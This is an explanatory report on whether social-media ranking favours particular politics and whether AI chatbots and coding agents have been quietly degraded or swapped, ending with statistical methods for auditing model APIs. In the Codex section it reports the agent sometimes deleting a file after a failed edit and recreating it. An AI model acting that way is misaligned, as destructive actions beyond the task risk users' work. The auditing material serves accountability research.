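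The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that Twitter's personalised ranking reduced the reach of mainstream conservative parties in 2020, but it does not refute the wider claim that Twitter suppressed conservatives. When Twitter hid or restricted a post, it did so in both groups. If a restriction cut a party's reach from 10% to 5% in the control group and from 20% to 10% in the personalised group, the measured amplification would still be 100%. The experiment also did not change search or trending topics, so it could not have detected the blacklists in the internal records. Twitter could have amplified conservative parties in the home feed while keeping particular conservatives out of search.

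The experiment doesn't explain why the right gained more. Twitter trained its ranking software to predict which posts each user would like, share or answer. Right-wing parties may have used Twitter in ways that suited this software, without anybody at the company intending to help them.

### The boost for Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023, Musk's post about the Super Bowl got 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to California that night to demand answers. About 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, Twitter's software was multiplying the ranking score of his posts by 1,000 and exempting them from a rule that stops one account from flooding the feed.

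Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). But two sets of outside data supported the report. Nickels (2023) writes in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* that Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology found that views of Musk's posts rose by 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took place. Graham collected the figures through a free research service that Twitter was about to close.

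The other data came from a study that happened to be running at the time. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's personalised feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Musk's posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the personalised ones, a gain of 1,236. No other account gained more than 144.

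This establishes that the feed amplified Musk's posts. Musk was extremely popular, which could explain some of the amplification, but Biden's official account rose only from 206 appearances to 295. The timing and the insiders' account make a deliberate change by far the most likely cause. The evidence of intent comes mainly from Platformer's sources, who also said, in partial defence, that some engineers thought Musk's posts had been appearing only about half as often as they should. That might justify doubling their reach, but it is a poor justification for multiplying one account's score by 1,000.

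A similar accusation in 2024 is much less certain. After Musk endorsed Donald Trump in July, views of his posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for a group of other prominent political accounts, according to Graham and Andrejevic (2024). His views rose by about 50% relative to theirs. X might have changed its software, or people might have become more interested in Musk once he joined the campaign. Graham and Andrejevic say nobody can tell without access to the company's systems.

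### Which politics X promotes

Several groups have tested whether X favours the right more generally. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 sock-puppet accounts before the US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most when X showed people posts by accounts they didn't follow.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 sock puppet accounts on X in the weeks after that election. A language model controlled each account, reading posts and deciding what to like or whom to follow based on a fixed description of an invented person. Right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common in the "For You" feed, where X's software selects the posts, than in the chronological "Following" feed. Left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common in "For You", a difference that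 could be due to chance. For right-leaning puppets, though, they were 17% less common, and that difference was statistically significant.

The researchers also tested X for hidden bias by changing the age, gender or location on a profile while keeping the description that guided its behaviour the same. On average, this made little difference. Two of 18 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one, and neither remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

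Real users' feeds show the same political tilt. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without X's help in the summer of 2023. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of what participants saw in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Because liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, a conservative who counted the posts on his screen might well have concluded that X was biased against him, even though its algorithm raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones.

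In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the February 2023 feeds to look for the cause. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the personalised feed than in the chronological one. They also posted more material that stirred up conflict, and Musk had replied to or shared posts from 99 of these accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics. Among accounts with similar posting styles, verification and attention from Musk, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage, but left-leaning ones were still at a disadvantage compared with neutral accounts.

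The software may therefore have rewarded anger and closeness to Musk without using anyone's politics directly. The platform would still favour one side if its owner's attention increased an account's reach and he gave it mostly to that side. The analysis is based on correlations, and Musk may have noticed some accounts because they were already spreading widely.

### Whether the feed changes opinions

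Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feed influences people, as accusations of manipulation usually assume. They randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed users' political views but not their party loyalties. Compared with similar users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

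Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were already using it. The algorithm seems to have led people who were new to it to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. This may help explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which only switched the algorithm off, found no change in attitudes. However, only about a quarter of the X users had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have differed from other people in ways the researchers could not measure.

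The experiment established that the algorithmic feed affected what users saw, and gave good evidence that it affected their opinions in 2023. It did not establish that X intended to change anyone's politics. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so software that selected posts only for their popularity might have had the same effect.

### YouTube's rabbit hole

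Around 2018, critics began to argue that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a path they called the rabbit hole. In an early audit, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used software to follow YouTube's links. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises their finding that there were routes to radical content through the channels YouTube recommended. Their method could not show how many people took those routes.

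Haroon and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 sock puppets left-wing or right-wing viewing histories and had them follow the recommendations. As the puppets followed more recommendations, a growing share of the recommended videos came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. The share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the puppets encountered at least one such video.

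Studies of real people gave a different impression. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few watched far-right videos, and the researchers found no sign that recommendations systematically led people to them. Milli and colleagues report that, in other studies, viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites.

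The two methods gave different results largely because sock puppets measure what YouTube offers to somebody who behaves in a certain way, while browsing histories record what people actually watch. Suppose 2.5% of recommendations lead to a problematic channel. A puppet that follows 20 in a row has a 40% chance of reaching at least one. A person who mostly watches channels she already knows, and follows two recommendations in an evening, has a 5% chance, and she can ignore the video when it appears. The puppet results also weight every invented viewer equally, however few real people resemble them.

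In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the methods by giving each pair of bots one real person's viewing history. One bot then continued to watch what that person had watched, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched partisan material less, especially when the person was a heavy consumer of it. These viewers' own choices influenced what they watched more than the recommendations did.

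Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were radicalising large numbers of ordinary viewers in those years, but they don't rule out harm to a small group. Browsing histories can also miss some of the algorithm's influence. On X, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them, and a YouTube subscription that looks like a free choice may have started with a recommendation years earlier. The results may not hold for other years, because YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos.

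Such audits have become harder to repeat. YouTube has withdrawn the data service that made many of them possible, according to Efstratiou and colleagues, and platforms are getting better at detecting automated accounts. When researchers repeated earlier TikTok audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned their accounts so quickly that they could not run the audit.

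## Have chatbots and coding assistants been secretly made worse?

A decline in an AI assistant is harder to check than the contents of a social feed, where an auditor can at least count posts, because a language model can answer the same question differently twice in a row. Users most often suspect throttling, in which a company launches an impressive model and then quietly reduces the computing behind it to save money. Some also suspect model substitution, in which the company serves a different or cheaper model than the one the customer selected. Companies have usually denied degrading their models on purpose, but since 2023 several investigations have confirmed changes and faults.

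### GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. According to a widely viewed claim, OpenAI was degrading the model to save computing power, which OpenAI denied. A paper then seemed to prove the users right.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two fixed versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, that OpenAI kept available to developers. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version got 51%, about the same as guessing. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 50% to 76%.

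The June version of GPT-4 had stopped showing its working. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". It classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite, so it got almost every composite right and almost every prime wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat. Companies regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards by fine-tuning, a cheaper form of training that can bring out a capability or suppress it. The first version of the paper they were answering had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites and found that the March version called almost all of them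 prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

The revised paper, which added the composites, complicates that conclusion, because the March version recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, much better than guessing. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, and about 95% of those in their range have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot the easy ones, and the June version, given the same prompt, no longer distinguished them from primes, so its accuracy did fall. But a tester would have to try other prompts to show that it had lost the capability,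 because a different wording might make it write out the steps again.

The paper's test of code had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer version was adding ordinary text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A person could easily delete the extra text, but it would have broken a product that ran the answers automatically.

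GPT-4 also improved on some tasks, and its score on questions that required several facts rose from 1% to 38%. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were improving or declining in general. His co-author Zaharia confirmed that they were not alleging deliberate degradation. Users who said that their old prompts had stopped working could therefore have been right, but the paper was not evidence that OpenAI had cut quality to save money.

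### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to report worse and less consistent answers. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed two bugs on 9 September and denied that it ever intentionally degraded its models "as a result of demand or other factors". By 17 September it had found a third bug and published an engineering postmortem.

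InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes the three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers configured for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for those chips. For almost two weeks, it affected how the small model Haiku 3.5 chose its next words.

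The 16% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many people had a bad experience. If requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 20 in that hour had a 97% chance of having at least one misrouted. If the error stayed with particular conversations, most users would have seen nothing wrong while a minority got poor service throughout. In that case, two people could have accurately reported opposite experiences.

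The nature of the bugs supports Anthropic's denial of intent. Corrupting text saves no computing, and a company trying to cut costs would be unlikely to introduce a different fault on each model. But the postmortem made a much broader claim: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Explaining three bugs doesn't establish that, and outsiders had no way to check it.

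Anthropic's routine tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, according to passages Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

### The model that ChatGPT switched

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many people preferred, noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that was now for show.

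OpenAI confirmed most of this. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It routed each message separately. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

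This was model substitution, and users had correctly identified it from outside. Their usual explanation, that the company was saving money, is less convincing. Reasoning models tend to use more computing per answer than ordinary ones, so they would be an odd way to cut costs, although Turley did not say how many messages went to them. No one established that the answers were worse, either. A more cautious reply may be better for a person in distress but worse for a novelist writing a sad scene.

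The stronger complaint was about consent. OpenAI had mentioned the plan in an earlier blog post, but Nield found that subscribers could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when it happened. Users would ask which model was active only if they already suspected a switch.

### Codex and the fault that OpenAI missed

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands as directed by a language model. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, includes the standing instructions, tools and memory handling. A fault in the harness can make a sound model seem incompetent.

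Complaints about Codex increased around September 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. The company's usage figures showed no immediate sign of a problem, but it assigned a team to investigate full time for a week. Staff switched to the version customers used. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on for some users, and triaged over 100 user reports a day. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux and his colleagues published the results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

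They did not find one large fault that would explain a steady decline. They found several small ones:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it.
- A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of words made it switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could go badly if something interrupted it.
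- Long conversations had become a problem in themselves. When the context window is nearly full, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Results got worse with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it.

The team also ruled out some possible causes. It found two stray line breaks in the text that reached the model but concluded that they made no difference. Changes to the prompt over the previous two months had not caused a decline either.

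Compaction shows how a product can get worse for its users without the company downgrading it. A developer who started with small tasks and moved on to longer ones would have had more compactions, and so worse answers, even if the software stayed the same. OpenAI also saw people connecting Codex to more outside tools, and in its tests Codex performed better with simpler setups.

Another fault had been present throughout the investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch traced it to a security measure that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October. Whenever Codex started, the measure erased certain environment variables, settings that programs use to find shared code on the computer. This did not affect most developers, but some scientific and machine-learning programs need those settings to find fast mathematical code or the graphics chip. Without them, the programs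 switched to slower methods instead of stopping with an error, and Codex gave no warning.

In his test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Work that should have used a graphics chip could run 100 to 300 times slower. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce the fault. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked him in the release notes. He was able to find the cause because OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex client, the part that runs on the user's computer. He couldn't have done that with a fault on OpenAI's servers.

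The fault slowed the programs that Codex ran but did not change the language model. It may still have contributed to the October complaints, when users said that tasks took too long and Sottiaux's team saw the model retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. Slow programs would cause both problems, although nobody has shown that they did in those sessions. The October report was honest about finding no single large cause, but this fault was one for the minority of users who relied on this kind of software.

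### Stella Laurenzo's session files

The dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced much more evidence from both sides. In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that it had become careless and forgetful. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers described this as gaslighting.

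Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chip company AMD, based her assessment of Claude Code on the session transcripts it saves on the user's computer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she analysed 6,852 of these files, containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, in which it opened a file, changed one or ran a command. She reported that Claude's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February, and that it had moved from studying the code before acting towards editing it straight away.

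Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to her on GitHub and Hacker News, objecting to the first measurement. In February, Anthropic had stopped showing Claude's reasoning on the screen because most people didn't read it and leaving it out reduced delays. Transcripts saved under this setting also omitted the reasoning. Cherny said the model was still thinking as before and the missing text had probably influenced her analysis.

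The objection is serious. If an analysis counts hidden reasoning as no reasoning, hiding it in two thirds of sessions would lower the measured average by 67%, even if Claude thought for just as long. Laurenzo held her records herself, but Anthropic had changed what the telemetry recorded.

The display setting can't explain her second measurement, the shift from reading files to editing them, because tool calls stay in the transcript whether or not the reasoning does. The shift could have come from a change in her work, since a project needs more reading in its early stages than when it is nearly finished. With over 230,000 calls, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the calls came from one source and may not represent other users.

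Cherny also brought up two changes that would have reduced how much Claude thought. From 9 February, the new model Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time, whereas earlier versions had a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. He defended both changes and explained how to undo them.

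### The three changes in Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. The table lists them alongside the two earlier changes Cherny had described.

| Change to Claude Code | In force (2026) | What Anthropic wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides how long to think | From 9 February | Better use of thinking time | Not among the causes in the postmortem |
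| Reasoning hidden from the screen | From February | Less delay | Saved transcripts lacked it too |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, fewer tokens used | Users found it less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | One clearing per break | Cleared again on every later turn |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | One test score fell by 3% |

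Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort was much faster on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer, because subscribers can use only a certain number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in a given period. Medium effort scored slightly lower in the company's tests, so Anthropic knew the change would lower quality, but it expected the loss to be small.

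Anthropic announced the change in a message in the program, and users could go back to high effort with a short command. In that respect the change was fairer than Apple's update, which owners could neither see nor refuse. But not everyone took in the message. One developer wrote on Hacker News that he had not known about the new default until the quality of his output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work as a result. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, presumably some because they liked it and others because they never connected the setting with their trouble. Anthropic eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

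The second change contained a bug. While a developer is working, Anthropic keeps the conversation in a temporary store, called a cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each turn. After a break the cache is empty, so the next message is slow and uses a lot of the user's allowance. InfoQ reports Cherny's example of someone returning after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

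The software instead dropped Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest piece. Suppose Claude had traced a login error to the database and started changing three files. After the first change, it could still see what it had edited but no longer had its reasons for the edit, so it might repeat the search or undo its own work. This matches the forgetfulness that users had described. The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some people's allowances ran out unusually fast. Users had complained about that separately, and some took it for a hidden price rise.

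Anthropic made the third change deliberately but did not intend the harm. It told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. During the investigation, two models scored 3% lower on one of a broader set of tests, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. "Bug" is not quite the right word for this, because the software was doing what its designers had told it to do.

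### What each side got right

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse for many of them, and for a time two of the causes overlapped. Many wrongly said that the model had deteriorated, when all three changes were in the harness. Software that used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for developers, was unaffected. A sceptic who tested the model through the API in March would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary.

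Anthropic was right that it had announced the lower effort setting and that anyone who counted the reasoning could be misled when some was missing, but it was wrong to suggest early on that the product was working properly. Its engineers started looking into reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and the clearing bug took more than a week to find after it appeared. The company credited the discovery to people who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

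The three changes in the postmortem don't fully explain Laurenzo's report, because she dated the drop in reasoning to late February, before any of them. Only the hidden reasoning and the switch to self-chosen thinking time came early enough to explain it. Either incomplete transcripts created most of the apparent drop, or letting the model decide made it think less, or both. Anthropic could settle this from its records of how many reasoning tokens Claude used each day, but the postmortem doesn't include them. InfoQ wrote that the symptoms she reported "align closely" with the three causes, which is reasonable for March and April but can't apply to February.

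Other outside measurements are hard to interpret. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these into one number, so the result can't be compared with the 3% that Anthropic found. The security company Veracode found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The figure for the older Opus 4.1 was 51%, so this is no evidence of a decline.

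After the postmortem, many users still suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was rationing it. In a statement to Nolan, Anthropic accepted that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but insisted that the problems had specific technical causes. Both can be true, since lower effort saves computing whatever the reason for choosing it, and Cherny had described medium effort as a good balance of intelligence against delay and cost. But the clearing bug wasted computing, because the model had to reprocess text that should have been in the cache. Anthropic also restored high effort while it was still short of capacity, although it may have done so for fear of losing customers. Only its internal discussions from March could show how much cost had mattered.

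One Reddit user later reported that the instructions to write briefly were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them, and he wrote a program to counteract them. InfoQ took the improvement he saw as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of his own remedy is weak evidence. Other users reported that Claude Code was passing parts of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. The postmortem does not address this. Such delegation is close to model substitution if a customer has chosen the most capable model and assumes that it does everything, but it is good engineering if the delegated tasks are easy. To decide which it is, someone would have to compare results on the same tasks with and without delegation.

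### Reasoning settings at OpenAI and Google

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had briefly lowered a reasoning setting behind its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sottiaux, by then head of core products, was responding on X to concerns about excessive usage. As Android Authority reported, he said his team was experimenting with different levels of reasoning effort, especially for jobs that several agents share, and that the setting was back at its original value. OpenAI also temporarily lifted the five-hour usage limit for paying users. Willison (2026) recorded the announcement on 12 July, along with the accompanying efficiency changes.

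In this case, the accusation of a secret reduction was correct. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the setting for a test and confirmed this after the test ended. But its statement did not establish how many users were in the test or how much worse their results were. The statement does suggest that OpenAI wanted to reduce consumption, as some users did. People had been complaining that the model consumed too much, and less reasoning makes an allowance last longer. Anthropic had faced the same conflicting demands in March, when some customers wanted quicker answers and others wanted better ones.

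The two companies' changes differed in what users could see. Anthropic moved the default from a setting labelled "high" to one labelled "medium", which anyone who looked could see. Such labels usually stand for a number. Cherny gave medium effort as 85, and people outside OpenAI have learned that the company's internal name for the equivalent is "juice". If a company lowers the number without changing the label, customers get no sign of the change and have no setting to switch back.

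Users have accused Google of running its Gemini app at a lower level of reasoning even when they select "high". Google had not responded when aiscroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* described the complaints, and the article offers no measurement to confirm them. It does cite a daily tracker for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, whose success rate fell from 58% to 50% within four days in March 2026. The tracker's published margins of error imply about 50 tasks a day, so the model solved 25 instead of 29. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

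Codex users had firmer evidence for another reduction that July. Their session logs recorded the size of the context window, and the usable figure fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Anyone with old logs could check this 27% drop without statistics. Its effect on quality is less certain, but OpenAI's findings from October 2025 suggest there was one. A smaller window fills sooner, so a job that generates a million tokens would need about three compactions instead of two, and Sottiaux's team had found that each compaction made the results worse.

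## Can an outsider detect that the language model behind a service has changed?

Codex users could read the size of their context window in a log. Logs are less useful for detecting model substitution, because they show whatever model name the company's server reported. An outsider who doubts that name has to judge from the answers. She can give the service the same test regularly and watch for changes in the score, or check whether its answers still follow the same statistical pattern.

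### MarginLab's daily tracker

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of all AI companies, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems. It built the tracker in response to Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. In late January 2026 the tracker showed that the share of tasks solved had fallen from 58% to 54% over a month, and labelled the fall statistically significant. Developers argued about the result in a Hacker News thread, which frontpage reproduces.

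A single day's score is too noisy to be much use. If each of the 50 tasks is an independent trial with a 58% chance of success, the standard error of the day's score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or 7 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 14 points either way, so a score of 46% or 70% would be unremarkable. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 79% when nothing has changed.

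Longer periods are better, but a four-point fall is still hard to detect. As with the ride prices, the gap has to be 2.80 standard errors for 80% power. Both periods contribute noise, so the number of independent runs needed in each is:

n = 2.80² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

At 50 runs a day, that takes 48 days for each period. MarginLab's developers put the cost of a day's runs at $100 to $150 at API prices, so the whole comparison would cost roughly $10,000 to $14,000. Comparing two 30-day periods of 1,500 runs each would have about 60% power.

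### Where the 58% came from

The result also depends on how precisely MarginLab had measured the starting figure. If the 58% and the 54% each came from 1,500 runs, any gap above 3.5 points would be significant, so the 4-point gap would just qualify. But one commenter noticed that the published graph began on 8 January, only three weeks before the discussion. If the 58% came from the first 350 runs and the 54% from the next 750, the gap would have to exceed 6.3 points to be significant. If the first week's score was also high by chance, it would have fallen afterwards without any change to Claude.

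Another commenter thought the tracker was treating the old score as exact and allowing for error only in the new one. The thresholds MarginLab later displayed fit this criticism. For 1,400 runs, MarginLab required a change of 2.3 points. The margin of error is about 2.6 points for one sample of that size and about 3.7 points for the difference between two.

However, MarginLab apparently repeats a fixed set of tasks, which makes its score steadier than the formula implies. Suppose Claude always solves 24 of the 50 tasks, never solves 16, and solves the other ten half the time. Its average is 58%, but only ten tasks vary, so the interval for one day shrinks from 14 points to about 6. Fewer than 500 runs in each period would then be enough to detect a four-point fall.

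However, the result covers only those 50 tasks, each worth two points. If a new release of Claude Code mishandled a tool that two of the tasks needed, the score would fall by four points and stay there, even if the release had little effect on anyone else's work. A task that always fails also can't reveal a decline, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, for example because the checks reject correct solutions. MarginLab selects its tasks and may have avoided some of these.

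A co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested in the thread that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. More tasks would make the result more general, and more runs would average out temporary problems such as overloaded servers. But at the developers' prices, even five runs a day would cost at least $3,000.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the thread that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and been removed on 28 January. Anthropic thus confirmed a fault, but not the month-long decline or a change of model, though some readers took the reply as confirmation of the tracker's result. The fault lasted about three days in 30, so it would have had to cut the score by 40 points on those days to lower the month's average by four points.

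MarginLab's tracker could not have separated a change in the model from a change in the harness, because it always tests the latest release of Claude Code, according to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. That is the right way to measure what customers get. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, instead tested every model with a uniform set-up to compare them fairly. A tracker could test the latest release and also hold the harness fixed by running an old release alongside the new one on the same day. If only the new release did worse, the cause would be the harness.

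Commenters proposed other comparisons that would have made the tracker more informative. One was to run an openly available model on the same tasks as a control, since a fall in its score would point to a problem with the test. Another commenter, antirez, argued that if Anthropic were sometimes serving a cheaper model, the score should drop abruptly to that model's level and later return. MarginLab had not measured the cheaper model, so nobody knew what level to look for. Several people suspected that Claude got worse when Americans started work. A daily test can't check this, but running the same tasks at quiet and busy hours could.

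### Model equality testing

A benchmark records only whether a long piece of work passes or fails. The second approach uses the text itself. A language model samples each token at random from probabilities it has calculated, so it has a distribution of possible answers to any prompt. Another model, or an altered copy of the same one, will usually have a different distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a method called model equality testing. It works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model. Some save money by quantising it, which means storing those numbers less precisely. An auditor can compare such a service with her own copy in four steps:

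1. She sends the same prompts several times each to the service and to her copy, with the same settings.
2. She measures the similarity of every pair of answers to a prompt, for instance by counting the positions at which they match.
3. She averages the similarity within the service's answers, within her copy's answers, and between the two groups. She then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
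4. She shuffles the answers between the groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the distributions differ.

Suppose the prompt asks for "heads" or "tails", and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The auditor's copy picks heads half the time, so two of its answers match 50% of the time. The service picks heads 80% of the time, so two of its answers match 68% of the time. An answer from the copy matches one from the service 50% of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. The result would be zero if the service also picked heads half the time.

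The method needs repeated answers to each prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a set-up close to the original, in which the service and the copy each answer every prompt ten times, so 200 paid requests cover only 20 prompts. Repetition also makes the test easier for a dishonest company to spot.

### The rank test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of API requests needed to one per prompt. The auditor still needs her own copy of the model to generate many answers, which takes computing time but adds no API charges. *API-TAIL* tested the method with 100 local answers per prompt.

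The auditor first gives every answer a score. At each position, her copy of the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and she looks up the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high. Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of scoring and found that this one best separated the models they compared.

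She then finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 97 of the 100, its position is 0.97. She can't conclude anything from one such answer, because a genuine model would score that high 3% of the time. But over many prompts, a genuine model's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 200 prompts, about 20 answers should fall above 0.9. If 40 do, the excess is nearly five standard deviations. The actual test, called the Cramér–von Mises test, measures unevenness over the whole range instead of at one cut-off.

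Zhu and colleagues used the test to distinguish Google's Gemma-2-9b from a version quantised to 4 bits per number. The test was more powerful than model equality testing in all their comparisons with the same number of paid requests. A company would also find it harder to recognise, because it can use ordinary users' questions.

### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests check whether the service matches the auditor's copy exactly, so an honest company's service can fail them. The company may choose a different temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. It may also discourage repetition or add its own standing instructions. Each of these choices changes the distribution of answers, and companies rarely document these choices.

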